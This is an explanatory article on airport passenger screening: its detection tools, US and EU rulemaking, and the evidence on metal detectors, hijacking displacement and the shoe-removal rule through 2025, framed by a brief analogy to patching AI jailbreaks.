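# Airport screening rules that answered the last attack: shoes, liquids, body scanners and the patching of AI jailbreaks

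## How airport checkpoints detect weapons and how their rules change

Airport security screening is the search of passengers, baggage and cargo for weapons and explosives before a flight. US airports adopted the basic form, a metal detector for the passenger and an X-ray machine for the bag, in the early 1970s after a wave of hijackings. Governments have added more measures since, many of them in response to a single attack or foiled plot. Shoe removal followed an attempted shoe bombing, and the limit on liquids followed a plot to use liquid explosives. Supporters say each addition closes a gap attackers had found. Critics say the patching will never end, because the next attacker will pick another method. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar dispute over jailbreaks, inputs that get an AI model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

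In the United States the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has run airport screening since Congress created the agency after the attacks of September 2001.

### What each tool finds and misses

The walk-through metal detector is an arch that emits a pulsed magnetic field and sounds an alarm when something, usually metal, disturbs the field. It finds guns and most knives but cannot detect an explosive that contains no metal. Even so, US checkpoints relied on it almost exclusively for the first search of a passenger's body from the early 1970s onward, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Airport Passenger Screening* (2009).

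X-ray machines do the same job for carry-on bags, but a screener has to interpret the image. The machines common in 2009 gave a single view, usually from above. They colored organic material and metal differently, so a dense organic block, which might be an explosive, stood out. Even a well-trained screener could still miss a gun or knife lying at an odd angle. Liquid explosives were extremely hard to detect with the equipment in use in 2006. Newer X-ray machines add a second view and software that marks suspicious items, though frequent false alarms can slow the line.

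In trace detection, a screener swabs a bag or a person, and a machine tests the sample for tiny amounts of explosive. The test works only if some residue has reached the sample, and it can't detect a gun or a ceramic knife. In 2004 TSA began trials of walk-through portals that blew puffs of air at passengers to collect particles, but it stopped deploying them because they proved unreliable.

In a pat-down, a screener searches the passenger by hand. A pat-down can detect almost any object, but it is slow and many passengers find it intrusive. The Congressional Research Service warned that screeners at a busy checkpoint may rush, and that respect for privacy limits how thoroughly they search.

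A body scanner, called advanced imaging technology in US documents, finds objects under clothing by bouncing electromagnetic waves off the body. It detects plastics, liquids and powders as well as metal, but it cannot identify the material, so an alarm leads to a pat-down of the flagged spot and sometimes a trace test. TSA called scanners the only technology that finds both metallic and non-metallic objects, whether explosive or not, in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), the regulation that formally authorized them. TSA wrote this while defending the scanners against legal objections, and it keeps their detection requirements classified.

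The CT (computed tomography) scanner builds a three-dimensional image of a bag and estimates the density of its contents. A screener can view the image from any angle, and software searches it for explosives and weapons. Cost has slowed its adoption. In TSA's budget figures for 2008 and 2009, a checkpoint CT unit cost about $507,000, compared with about $200,000 for a multi-view X-ray machine. The trade group Airlines for America (A4A) told Congress in its *TSA Modernization Testimony* (2026) that at current funding, CT scanners will not reach every US checkpoint until fiscal year 2049. TSA has said that with enough money it could finish by 2029. Until every checkpoint has CT, any nationwide rule on carry-on bags has to work in lanes that still have older X-ray machines.

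The table assumes a weapon made of metal and explosives with no metal parts.

| Tool | Metal weapon | Solid explosive | Liquid explosive | Powder explosive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk-through metal detector (person) | Finds it | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Single-view X-ray (bag) | Usually shows it; an odd angle can disguise it | May show a dense organic mass | Shows a container, not what it holds | Shows a container, not what it holds |
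| Trace detection (person or bag) | Misses it | Finds it if residue is present | Finds it if residue is present | Finds it if residue is present |
| Pat-down (person) | Finds the object | Finds the object, not its material | Finds the container | Finds the container |
| Body scanner (person) | Finds the object | Finds the object, not its material | Finds the object, not its material | Finds the object, not its material |
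| CT scanner (bag) | Finds it | Can flag it by density | Can flag it by density, depending on the software | Can flag it by density, depending on the software |

These entries describe what a tool can do when used well, and screeners often do worse. In covert tests in 2006, screeners missed 75 percent of fake bombs at Los Angeles and 60 percent at Chicago O'Hare, according to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service. The following year, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, carried the parts of two devices through checkpoints, and screeners stopped none of them. TSA replied that such results look worse than they are because testers hide items in ways meant to expose specific weaknesses. Once officers consistently find the test items, the testers switch to harder ones.

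### Who writes the rules

TSA regulates airports and airlines in the United States. About 300 foreign airports have direct flights to the United States, but TSA cannot give them orders, as GAO's *International Aviation Security* (2019) explains, so it imposes conditions on the airlines that fly from them. It issues "security directives" to US carriers and "emergency amendments" to foreign carriers, often with much the same content.

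The main law in Europe is the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 300/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), which replaced common rules adopted in December 2002 in response to the September 2001 attacks. The European Commission adopts detailed implementing rules, such as a 2010 regulation that has since been replaced, and these apply directly in every member state. National governments can impose stricter measures on the basis of a risk assessment. Elsewhere, a national ministry or department usually sets the rules, as Transport Canada does in Canada.

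Governments agree on common security standards through the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, and must then put them into practice. TSA inspects foreign airports against these standards. ICAO also advises on new threats. In July 2017, an ICAO task force recommended ways to deal with explosives hidden in electronic devices without banning the devices, according to an EU summary on the legislative tracking site Parltrack.

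### Emergency orders and ordinary rulemaking

US agencies ordinarily make rules through "notice and comment", in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, responds to them and only then issues a binding rule. This can take years, as it did for body scanners. TSA began deploying them in 2008 without notice and comment. On July 15, 2011, a federal appeals court ordered the agency to carry out the procedure, as the D.C. Circuit (2025) recalled in a later case. TSA published its proposal in March 2013 and the final rule in March 2016. The scanners stayed in use throughout.

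An agency that makes a rule without asking for public comment may lose in court. In October 2020 TSA proposed random searches of airport workers entering secured areas. It asked only airport operators for comment and made the rule final in April 2023. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration* (2025), the D.C. Circuit held that TSA should have let the public, including the workers themselves, comment. The court left the requirement in force while TSA works on a replacement, because dropping it would pose a security risk. Two months later TSA let airports pause the parts that had not yet taken effect, such as explosives-detection equipment, according to AAAE's *Security Policy Alert* (2025), a bulletin from an association of airport executives.

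The U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration* section makes an exception for emergencies. If the head of TSA decides that transportation security requires an immediate order, the agency issues it without notice, a comment period or prior approval from the Secretary of Homeland Security. A neighboring section requires a board of senior officials from several departments to ratify or reject the order within 30 days. Without ratification, the order lapses after at most 90 days.

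TSA's regulations also let it issue an emergency amendment to the security program that each airport or airline must maintain. The amendment is also binding immediately, and DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation*, a notice from TSA's parent department, states that it does not need ratification by the board. Judge Rao's opinion in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration* (2026) upheld one such amendment, on cybersecurity. The opinion did not decide whether ratification was needed, because the airport had not first raised the issue with TSA. The European Commission also has an urgency procedure for cases where the normal time limits are too long.

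An emergency order can therefore take effect within hours of being signed, but writing it may take much longer. GAO found that TSA needs weeks to extend an existing directive to new locations, and that a worldwide directive on electronics in 2017 took several months. TSA revised that directive twice within three months of issuing it. One foreign airline told GAO that earlier consultation could have made some of those revisions unnecessary.

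Emergency orders also tend to stay in force for years. Under TSA policy, directives are temporary and should eventually be canceled or moved into the airlines' standing security programs. But of the 46 directives covering flights to the United States in March 2019, 25 were more than five years old, and TSA had renewed or updated each directive an average of five times. TSA officials said the threats behind the old threat-based directives still existed. Some airlines disagreed and complained that better screening technology had made some requirements pointless.

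### Reactive rules, adaptive attackers and displacement

A reactive rule is a screening requirement that a government adopts in response to a particular attack or plot and that targets the method used. Many aviation security rules are not reactive in this sense. Of the 46 directives GAO counted, 18 addressed weaknesses at foreign airports, such as inadequate perimeter fencing. The 2023 worker-screening rule came from a general concern about insiders.

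An adaptive attacker learns what the defense checks for and changes method or target. TSA assumes it faces such attackers. In its 2016 scanner rule, TSA agreed with commenters that terrorists test current measures to find weaknesses, and it listed several recent bombs as evidence that they keep developing new designs. Some of those commenters argued that responding to each new hiding place is unsustainable because there will always be another, but TSA did not accept that conclusion.

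Displacement, which economists call substitution, is a shift of attacks to another method, place or target after a government makes one of them harder. The Congressional Research Service identified two ways this could happen at US airports. Passengers usually go through screening only once, at the airport where they start, so better machines at large airports could make small airports more attractive to an attacker. Slower screening also creates longer lines of unsearched people in front of checkpoints, and TSA has conceded that long lines could pose a security risk. Lawful businesses also shift their activity in response to narrow rules. Industry representatives told GAO that shippers may truck cargo into another country before loading it, to avoid measures that apply only at certain airports.

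### Five questions about a reactive rule

The same five questions can be put to every reactive rule in the airline record.

1. Was the gap known before the plot? An earlier attack by the same method, an official warning or a failed covert test would all count as knowledge. If the gap was known, the plot changed the government's priorities more than its information.
2. How long did the rule take? The first emergency order and the permanent rule can be years apart, so each needs its own date.
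3. Would the rule have caught the device that prompted it? The answer depends on the airport where the attacker boarded as well as on the equipment. TSA itself notes that the main bomb plots since 2009 began abroad, where its own officers do not run the checkpoints.
4. What did attackers do next? A later plot that uses a different method fits displacement, but it does not prove that the rule caused the change. Deterrence is harder still to observe. TSA quotes a Supreme Court opinion that calls a low incidence of attacks "a hallmark of success", but attacks would also be rare if few people were attempting them.
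5. Has the government withdrawn the rule? It may have canceled the requirement, relaxed it or replaced it with a machine. Withdrawal does happen: TSA canceled 32 of the 78 directives on US-bound flights that were in force at some point between fiscal year 2012 and March 2019. For 12 of the 32, however, it moved the measures into new directives.

### Plots and rules by date

The Congressional Research Service's 2012 study *Airport Body Scanners* lists several of the plots below as events that shifted the focus of US policy toward bombs carried by passengers.

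- 1968 to 1972: hijackings of US airliners; metal detectors and X-ray machines at airports from the early 1970s.
- September 2001: hijackings of four US airliners; creation of TSA, and common EU rules in December 2002.
- December 2001: attempted shoe bombing; shoe removal.
- August 2006: liquid-bomb plot against transatlantic flights; an immediate ban on carry-on liquids, then the 3-1-1 rule on small containers from September 2006.
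- December 2009: underwear bomb on a flight to Detroit; faster deployment of body scanners.
- 2010: bombs in air-cargo parcels from Yemen; tighter cargo rules.
- April 2012: recovery of an improved underwear bomb by a foreign intelligence service.
- 2015: bombing of Metrojet Flight 9268 after it left Egypt.
- 2017: intelligence about bombs in laptops; limits on large electronics in the cabin, and a worldwide TSA directive in June.
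- July 2017: plot in Australia with bomb parts sent by air cargo from Turkey; TSA directives on cargo from Turkey in September 2017, and limits on powders in 2018.
- 2024: a second parcel plot; further cargo rules.

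## Metal detectors after the hijackings of 1968 to 1972

The first recorded hijacking of a US airliner took place on May 1, 1961, when a hijacker diverted a National Airlines flight from Miami to Cuba. Seven more followed through 1967. In *An Economic Study of U.S. Aircraft Hijacking, 1961-1976* (1978), Landes counted 124 successful and attempted hijackings of US airliners between 1968 and 1972.

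Until 1972 most hijackers wanted to be flown to Cuba. In November 1971 a man known as D. B. Cooper instead collected a $200,000 ransom and parachuted out of the plane. Police never found him, and imitators soon followed. A much smaller group of hijackers belonged to political organizations such as the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine (PFLP), which used hostages to win the release of prisoners.

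### Twelve years to a universal search

The US pilots' union asked for preflight passenger searches in 1961, but the airlines feared offending their customers, according to *Skyjacking Crime Control Models* (Minor, 1975). Congress instead set a minimum sentence of 20 years for hijacking and a maximum of death. In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversaw aviation security before the TSA existed, ordered pilots to lock cockpit doors in flight. A hijacker could still threaten the passengers and cabin crew, and the FAA partly dropped the order 16 months later.

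In February 1969 the FAA set up a task force on hijacking. *Task force deterrence of air piracy* (Reighard and Dailey, 1978) describes the system the task force developed, which combined a behavioral profile with a magnetometer, an early metal detector. Airlines checked only passengers who resembled past hijackers. Three major airlines had adopted the system by January 1970. A month later someone hijacked an Eastern Air Lines plane at Newark while the system was in use, and the FAA conceded that it was "primarily a deterrent".

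After the PFLP destroyed four airliners in September 1970, the government expanded its force of armed sky marshals to about 1,200, then moved most of them to ground duty the next year. The FAA tightened screening three times in 1972. The last of these changes, in August, required airlines to search anyone who fit the profile before letting them board. In October four hijackers shot their way onto a plane and killed a gate agent.

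From January 5, 1973, the government required electronic screening of every passenger and inspection of every carry-on bag. In February the FAA added police officers at the checkpoints, and the United States and Cuba agreed to extradite or punish hijackers. By then officials had known of the gap for almost 12 years, and the surge in hijackings had lasted five.

Minor's figures, taken from FAA records, show what happened next. They include failed attempts and attacks on private and charter aircraft.

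| Year | Attempts on US aircraft | Of these, successful | Attempts on other countries' aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 22 | 18 | 13 |
| 1969 | 40 | 33 | 47 |
| 1970 | 27 | 18 | 56 |
| 1971 | 27 | 12 | 31 |
| 1972 | 31 | 10 | 31 |
| 1973 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 1974 | 7 | 3 | 19 |

### Did screening cause the fall?

Hijackings might have declined without the screening rule. Some observers thought hijacking was a fad that had run its course, and others tied it to the social unrest of the late 1960s. The agreement with Cuba also removed a refuge for hijackers.

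Landes, an economist, tried to separate these causes. He counted hijackings in each quarter and used regression to relate the count to a hijacker's chance of capture, chance of prison if caught, and likely sentence. He then fitted the equation to data ending in 1972 and used it to predict the next four years, assuming no universal screening and no further rise in the chance of capture. It predicted between 41 and 60 more hijackings than the 11 that took place from 1973 through the third quarter of 1976. (His closing summary puts the upper figure at 67, but his cost estimates rest on 60.)

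Landes attributed about 55 percent of the reduction to the checkpoint itself, which caught some would-be hijackers and discouraged others, and the rest to a higher chance of capture once a hijacking had begun. The agreement with Cuba explains part of that higher chance. Screening also contributed, because a hijacker who claims to have a weapon after passengers have been searched is more likely to be bluffing, which gives the crew more reason to resist.

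To test the theory that hijacking was a fad, Landes used hijackings outside the United States as a measure of how fashionable the crime was. He estimated that halving the number of foreign hijackings from 1968 to 1972 would have prevented 19 to 23 US hijackings, and that raising the chance of capture from its average of 45 percent to 80 percent would have prevented 68 to 78.

Screening generally did not cover helicopters, charter flights and private planes. Minor's tables show 13 hijacking attempts on such US aircraft in 1968–1972 and five in 1973–1974, or about 2.6 a year before the rule and 2.5 a year after. Over the same periods, attempts on scheduled airliners fell from 134 to four, and one of those four came three days before the rule took effect. If hijacking had been a passing fad, attempts should have fallen for both kinds of aircraft. The figures also weaken Minor's suggestion that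 hijackers had moved to small aircraft, although five incidents are too few to settle it.

The rule was expensive for its time. Landes put the net cost at $194 million over the period, in 1974 dollars, or between $3.24 million and $9.25 million for each hijacking prevented. These figures exclude the time passengers spent in line. The benefits would have matched the cost only if a hijacking did $77,000 to $219,000 worth of harm to each passenger on board. Landes did not estimate that harm, so his figures do not show whether the rule was worth the money. Passengers paid for it through a 59-cent surcharge on each flight coupon, and most seem to have thought it worthwhile. The FAA said in June 1973 that it might return to a version of the profile, but it backed down because of public opposition. Universal screening has stayed in force since.

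### Which hijackers gave up

The most detailed study of hijackers' motives is *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* (Dugan, LaFree and Piquero, 2005), which covers 826 attempts around the world from 1947 to 1985. The researchers used a hazard model to estimate which conditions shortened or lengthened the time until the next attempt. Because the detectors, the police officers and the agreement with Cuba were introduced almost together in early 1973, they had to treat all three as a single measure.

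After those measures, new hijacking attempts on flights leaving the United States occurred at about one-fifth of the rate the model predicts without them. Worldwide, the rate of attempts by hijackers without a terrorist motive fell by about 63 percent. For terrorist hijackers, the estimated fall was 47 percent, but it was not statistically significant.

Dugan and colleagues had too little data to conclude, as they do, that the measures had no impact on terrorist hijackings. They had only 123 terrorist cases, and the 95 percent confidence interval implied by their estimate runs from a fall of about 76 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. The difference between terrorists and other hijackers was not significant either, and the researchers call the support for it weak. The measures may have deterred terrorists less than other hijackers, or the sample may be too small to tell.

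Screening may also have prevented hijackings indirectly, by leaving fewer successful ones to copy. In the same data, more attempts followed when several hijackings succeeded close together, but not when several attempts occurred close together regardless of outcome. Robert Holden estimated in an earlier study, summarized by Dugan and colleagues, that each successful US hijacking for transport led to an average of 0.75 further attempts, and each successful extortion hijacking to two. After early 1973, the estimated chance that a hijacking begun in the United States would succeed dropped from 30 percent to 5 percent.

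Only five of the terrorist hijackings in the data began in the United States, so the steep US decline was almost entirely in hijackings for transport, ransom or personal reasons. These hijackers had few good substitutes. Someone who wanted to reach Cuba gained nothing by kidnapping a diplomat. A ransom seeker could in principle have tried another form of extortion, but ransom hijackings with a parachute escape were already failing. Landes counted 18 attempts, none after 1972, and only Cooper's succeeded. Minor thought thwarted hijackers were unlikely to turn to other crimes, because most had planned poorly and acted on impulse, but he had no data on what they did instead.

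The decline was also interrupted. Hijackers made 20 attempts on flights from the United States in 1980 and 21 in 1983, both close to the levels of the early 1970s. The country had none from 1992 through 1999.

### Did terrorist groups switch methods?

Terrorist groups had more options, because a group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can take hostages in a building instead of on a plane. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler expected such groups to switch to other kinds of attack and looked for this displacement in data.

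Their main source was ITERATE, a database of terrorist incidents compiled largely from news reports. It covers only transnational terrorism, meaning incidents that involve people or institutions from more than one country (Enders and Sandler, 2001, *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*). If a group switched from hijacking to attacking its compatriots at home, the data would not include the new attacks.

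Early studies took one type of attack at a time and asked whether its level changed after a policy began. Researchers call this intervention analysis. It can show that hijackings fell and kidnappings rose, but it treats the two as unrelated. A vector autoregression analyzes several types together. It predicts each quarter's count of hijackings from recent counts of hijackings, kidnappings, assassinations and so on, and does the same for every other type. In symbols:

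y(t) = c + A₁y(t−1) + … + Aₚy(t−p) + bD(t) + e(t)

Here y(t) is the list of counts for quarter t, and the A terms describe how past counts of every type affect present ones. D(t) is 0 before the policy and 1 afterward. The b term has one value for each type of attack, giving the policy's immediate effect on that type. The c term is a constant, and e(t) is the variation the model does not explain.

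The long-run effect of screening can be larger than the immediate one. In an invented example, screening immediately cuts hijackings by three a quarter, and half of any change carries over into the next quarter. The reduction grows to 4.5 in the second quarter and 5.25 in the third, and approaches six. If quarters with fewer hijackings also tend to precede quarters with more kidnappings, the model also predicts more kidnappings after screening begins.

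*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) applied this method to quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors reduced hijackings and attacks on diplomats, but assassinations, kidnappings and "barricade missions", in which attackers hold hostages inside a building, increased. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) had also found fewer hijackings and more hostage-taking of other kinds. International agreements against terrorism made no detectable difference.

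These results are consistent with displacement, but the switch in the equation captures every lasting change that began in early 1973. If kidnappings became more common for another reason, such as a new conflict or a new group, the estimated effect of metal detectors could include that increase. The date is also only approximate outside the United States, because airports in other countries installed detectors at different times.

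### The Campbell review

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) tried to combine all the sound evidence in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, a Campbell review, which involves searching the literature systematically and pooling the results. Among more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, they found seven non-medical evaluations that met a moderate standard of rigor, five of which covered airport screening. The table shows the pooled estimates, in events per unit of time.

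| Outcome | Average change | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | 3.68 to 9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to 0.998 |

The first interval is not centered on its estimate, so one of its ends is probably a misprint, but the fall in hijackings is clear whichever end is wrong. The rise in other attacks is also statistically significant, but the combined figure is not, because its interval includes zero.

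The combined figure is an average of separate findings, not a count of all attacks, so it cannot support the conclusion that screening merely moved terrorism around. If screening led to six fewer hijackings, two more kidnappings and one more assassination, the total would fall by three, but the average across the three categories would fall by only one. The average also depends on how many findings of each kind researchers happened to publish. Nor does the lack of statistical significance show that the effect was zero, since the interval allows for a drop of almost three events as well as a rise of one.

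The averages also rest on less independent evidence than the number of findings suggests. The review's chart of screening results lists 16 findings, one from Landes and 15 from four studies by Enders, Sandler or their co-author Jon Cauley. Those four studies drew mainly on ITERATE or the chronologies behind it, over largely the same years. Pooling assumes that findings are independent, but several of these measure the same policy against overlapping outcomes. One study counted attacks by month and the others by quarter, which makes "per unit of time" hard to interpret. Lum and colleagues warn that their pooled figures are exploratory and only illustrative.

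A count of attacks also treats them all as equally harmful. A hijacking can endanger more than a hundred people, yet most US hijackers of the period flew to Cuba without killing anyone. A kidnapping usually threatens far fewer people, while an assassination by definition kills. The total harm could therefore have risen or fallen while the number of attacks held steady. Enders and Sandler describe, for example, how fortifying US embassies reduced attacks on them, which had usually injured no one, but assassinations of staff away from the grounds increased.

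None of the five studies uses data from after 1996, so none tested the later rules on shoes, liquids and body scanners. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, calls airport screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings but cautions that the results may not apply to present-day airports.

### Was the substitution one for one?

A stronger claim appears outside the journals, in Bocchino's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, an article from Enders's university. Bocchino reports that Enders found a "1-1 substitution" from hijackings into other complex attacks, such as kidnappings. On this account, metal detectors changed the number of hijackings but not the total number of terrorist incidents.

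The pooled estimates of 6.25 fewer hijackings and 6.75 more other attacks are close to the one-for-one ratio in that claim, but the second number covers bombings, armed attacks and incidents with deaths or injuries, as well as the kidnappings and hostage-takings Enders had in mind. The estimates are also very uncertain, since the ends of the two intervals allow anything from about 0.4 to about three additional attacks for each hijacking prevented. The 1993 paper's abstract reports which attacks rose and which fell, but gives no one-for-one ratio.

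The article also presents Enders's result as a correction to Landes, although they studied different populations. Landes counted US hijackings, very few of which were committed by terrorists, while Enders counted transnational terrorist incidents worldwide. Even if terrorist groups had replaced every hijacking with a kidnapping, that would not mean that the people who had been hijacking planes to Cuba took up kidnapping, and no study has found that they did.

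Generalizing from his work, Enders told Bocchino that "defensive policies do little to thwart terrorism" and that governments should instead go after terrorists' money, weapons and recruits. Yet Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) judged metal detectors the most successful of the four policies they compared. The other three were embassy security, tougher US laws and the 1986 air strike on Libya.

### Is displacement inevitable?

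Criminologists who study how to remove opportunities for crime have long doubted that displacement is inevitable. In their research, offenders who meet an obstacle often give up, and crime sometimes falls even in places the measure did not cover, an effect they call "diffusion of benefits". This may happen because offenders do not know exactly where the new protection ends.

In *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion Following the Introduction of Airport Metal Detectors*, Hsu and Apel (2015) applied this approach to terrorism. They used a different source, the Global Terrorism Database, and followed only the groups that had attacked aviation before the detectors arrived. This tests displacement better than a worldwide count does, because these groups had used the method that governments were now making harder and so had the most need to switch to another.

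Looking at methods, targets and weapons, Hsu and Apel found displacement in some respects and diffusion of benefits in others. This is evidence against both the view that every blocked attack reappears elsewhere and the view that displacement can be ignored. In their data, however, the decline of a terrorist group could look like a benefit of metal detectors. Groups split, lose members and collapse for reasons unrelated to airports, and a group in decline would carry out fewer attacks of every kind.

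Much of the disagreement arises because the two sides have different attackers in mind. The checkpoint blocked the only workable method for people who needed an airplane to get to Cuba, and most of them seem to have given up, judging by the US figures. Organizations seeking hostages or attention could attack other targets. There is fairly good evidence that some of them did switch, but nobody has reliably measured how many attacks moved or whether the new ones did more harm.

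## Shoe removal after the December 2001 bombing attempt

On December 22, 2001, Richard Reid, a British man who called himself an al-Qaeda operative, boarded American Airlines Flight 63 from Paris to Miami with explosives hidden in the soles of his shoes. He carried no gun or knife, the hijackers' weapons that the FAA had designed the universal search of 1973 to find.

Officials in Paris were suspicious of Reid and refused to let him board, but they let him onto a flight the next day. The metal detector could not detect his non-metallic explosive. An X-ray machine might have shown something odd in the soles of his shoes, but the machine was used for bags, and he was wearing the shoes.

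After the meal service, passengers smelled smoke. Hermis Moutardier, a flight attendant, found Reid trying to light a match and warned him that smoking was not allowed. A few minutes later she saw him holding a lit match, with a shoe in his lap. He pushed her to the floor and bit a second attendant, Cristina Jones, before crew and passengers overpowered him and tied him up. The bomb never went off, and the plane landed safely in Boston with about 200 people aboard. Reid pleaded guilty and received three life sentences plus 110 years.

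Richard Reid may not have been the only recruit. Mohammed Mansour Jabarah, a Canadian who agreed to cooperate with US authorities, said that al-Qaeda's Khalid Sheikh Mohammed had enlisted a second man for an identical attack. But Jabarah also blamed that man for an airliner crash in New York in November 2001, which investigators traced to pilot error, so his account is weak evidence.

### From an optional check to a rule for everyone

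The shoe rule came more than four and a half years after Reid's attempted bombing, though news reports often mention the two together as if one had quickly followed the other. Screeners began X-raying shoes in late 2001, after Reid's arrest, but the scans stayed optional for several years, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *TSA: X-rays Do Detect Explosives*. During that time a bomber could keep his shoes on and hope that nobody selected him for a closer search.

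TSA made shoe removal compulsory in August 2006, days after British police broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic flights with liquid explosives. The agency gave two different dates for the change. TSA (2006) said in an August 13 press release that it would "now require" all passengers to take off their shoes for X-ray. Two days later, the head of TSA dated the mandate to August 10, when the government raised the threat level for aviation to orange, or high (Hawley, 2006, *Remarks By Assistant Secretary For TSA Kip Hawley On X-ray Shoe Screening*). Officers may have begun checking more shoes under the August 10 alert, but passengers first heard of a nationwide requirement on August 13.

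| Period | Shoe removal at US checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Late 2001 to August 2006 | Optional |
| From August 2006 | Compulsory for every passenger |
| From 2011 | Exemptions for children aged 12 and under, the first members of PreCheck and, soon afterward, people aged 75 and over |
| From 2013 | Exemption open to travelers who pay to join PreCheck |
| From July 8, 2025 | No longer routine for anyone |

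TSA's stated reason also shifted within those few days. In its August 13 release, the agency said the rule would make screening more efficient and "eliminate confusion for travelers". That reason has little to do with shoe bombs, but it is plausible, because passengers have to guess what each officer wants when a check is optional, and a line moves more smoothly when everyone does the same thing. By August 15 Hawley was calling the rule an additional security measure. An undated TSA web page, *All Shoes Must Be Screened*, claimed a gain in both security and efficiency.

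Two years later, TSA gave a further justification in a blog post, *Leave your shoes on?* (2008). The agency conceded that the policy was unpopular but said intelligence showed that terrorists were "still very interested in hiding items in their shoes". Outsiders cannot check this claim, but if it was also true in 2006, it would explain why TSA used a plot involving liquids as the occasion for a rule about shoes.

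John Linder, a Republican on the House Homeland Security Committee, complained about the emergency measures that August. "We're always fighting the last war," he said in AviationPros' *Federal Officials Re-Evaluating Airport Security*, adding that intelligence, not screening, had stopped the British plot. His complaint fits the shoe rule especially well, because that rule targeted the method used in the 2001 attempt rather than the one planned in the British plot.

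### What an X-ray of a shoe can show

The new rule drew criticism within a day. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had concluded in an April 2005 report that the X-ray machines used on passengers' shoes could not detect explosives, and HeraldNet's *Airport X-rays can't find explosives hidden in shoes* (2006) pointed out that TSA had imposed the rule anyway. Hawley responded at a press conference by showing a newly declassified training image of simulated explosives in a pair of shoes. He said anyone could see the difference between a shoe with a bomb and one without.

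Both sides could be right, because they were using "detect" in different senses. The X-ray machines of 2006 gave an officer a picture but did not identify explosives in shoes or sound an alarm. The officer had to notice that a sole looked wrong or that someone had tampered with it. TSA said it had trained more than 31,000 officers to recognize improvised bombs, with four hours of refresher training a month. But an altered pair is much easier to spot next to a normal pair than among thousands of shoes on a working day, and screeners did badly in that year's covert tests. X-raying shoes was still better than relying on the metal detector to check them.

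The rule might not have caught Reid himself, because he boarded in Paris and TSA's officers work at US airports. Unless the French authorities or the airline had imposed the same check there, he could have walked through security in the same shoes in 2007.

Many governments never required every passenger to take off their shoes. The European Union's screening rules, for instance, require passengers to remove coats and jackets and let the screener decide whether to ask for more. A screener can then X-ray a pair of heavy boots, or swab them for traces of explosive, without holding up the rest of the line. This saves a lot of time, but the screener might not pick out a bomber in ordinary-looking shoes.

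The 2006 plotters chose liquids rather than shoes, and the December 2009 bomber hid his device in his underwear. The shoe rule is unlikely to have caused this change in method, because the 2006 plotters made their plans while shoe removal was still optional in the United States, and both plots targeted flights that started abroad.

### The exemptions

In September 2011 Janet Napolitano, then the Homeland Security secretary, said that passengers would eventually be able to keep their shoes on. TSA began with those it considered least dangerous. That year it exempted children aged 12 and under, and soon afterward it exempted people aged 75 and over.

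The largest exemption was PreCheck, which gives lighter screening to travelers who pass a background check. It started in 2011 with a limited group. Axios' *TSA's shoe removal rule gets the boot* (2025) dates the exemption to 2013, when members of the public could pay to join. By 2025 membership cost about $78 for five years, and the average wait in a PreCheck lane was under ten minutes.

All these exemptions depended on who the passenger was, not on any improvement in the machines that examined shoes. TSA judged that some people were so unlikely to carry a bomb that it could skip the check. This is a reasonable use of limited time if the judgment is accurate, but it also gives an adaptive attacker a reason to look for a recruit with a clean record. For more than a decade before 2025, the exemptions let a growing number of people walk through US checkpoints in shoes that nobody had X-rayed.

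TSA had meanwhile been looking for a machine that could screen shoes while passengers wore them. The 2008 blog post described a search for alternatives, and some airports tried shoe scanners in the following years.

### July 8, 2025

On July 7, 2025, some airports stopped requiring passengers to take off their shoes. The next day Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended the requirement at every US airport, though officers could still ask individual passengers to remove their shoes.

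Much of the official case concerned comfort and speed. TSA's press release, *DHS to End 'Shoes-Off' Travel Policy* (2025), promised more "hospitality" and shorter waits. Due (2025) reported in *DHS: TSA to end 'Shoes-Off' travel policy* that Noem also wanted airports to run more efficiently before the World Cup and the Olympics.

On security, Noem cited technology and the layers of screening added over the years. "We have the technology now," she said (Michigan Public, *Shoes off at the airport?*, 2025). The equipment differed from airport to airport, but Noem said DHS had evaluated it at each one and was "fully confident" in it (Ali, *Homeland Security ends mandatory shoe removal at airport screening*, 2025).

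Most of the security layers that DHS named check identity, so they may keep a known terrorist off a plane but cannot detect anything hidden in a shoe. K-LOVE's *Effective Immediately* quotes the department on identity verification and Secure Flight, which compares passengers' details with government watch lists. AARP noted that Noem also cited REAL ID, the stricter standard for driver's licenses that airports had begun enforcing two months earlier.

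Better machines did not clearly help either. CT scanners would have made X-raying shoes more useful than it was in 2006, but only for shoes that went through them. Once passengers kept their shoes on, body-screening equipment had to check the shoes instead.

### The inspector general's tests

That equipment soon came into question. Joseph Cuffari, the DHS inspector general, runs an internal watchdog office whose investigators try to carry simulated weapons and explosives past screeners. On August 26, 2025, seven weeks after the change, Cuffari sent Noem a "Seven-Day Letter", a rarely used notice of an urgent problem.

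The full findings are classified. According to press accounts based on people familiar with the report, some of TSA's body scanners cannot scan shoes, so ending shoe removal had opened a new security gap. The accounts differ on how many scanners have this problem. The *Wall Street Journal*, as quoted in Raw Story's *Kristi Noem caught covering up key flaw in her own security policy*, wrote "some". IBTimes UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning* (2026) wrote "many", and other reports used no qualifier. The *Journal*'s wording is the safest because it is closest to the original sources.

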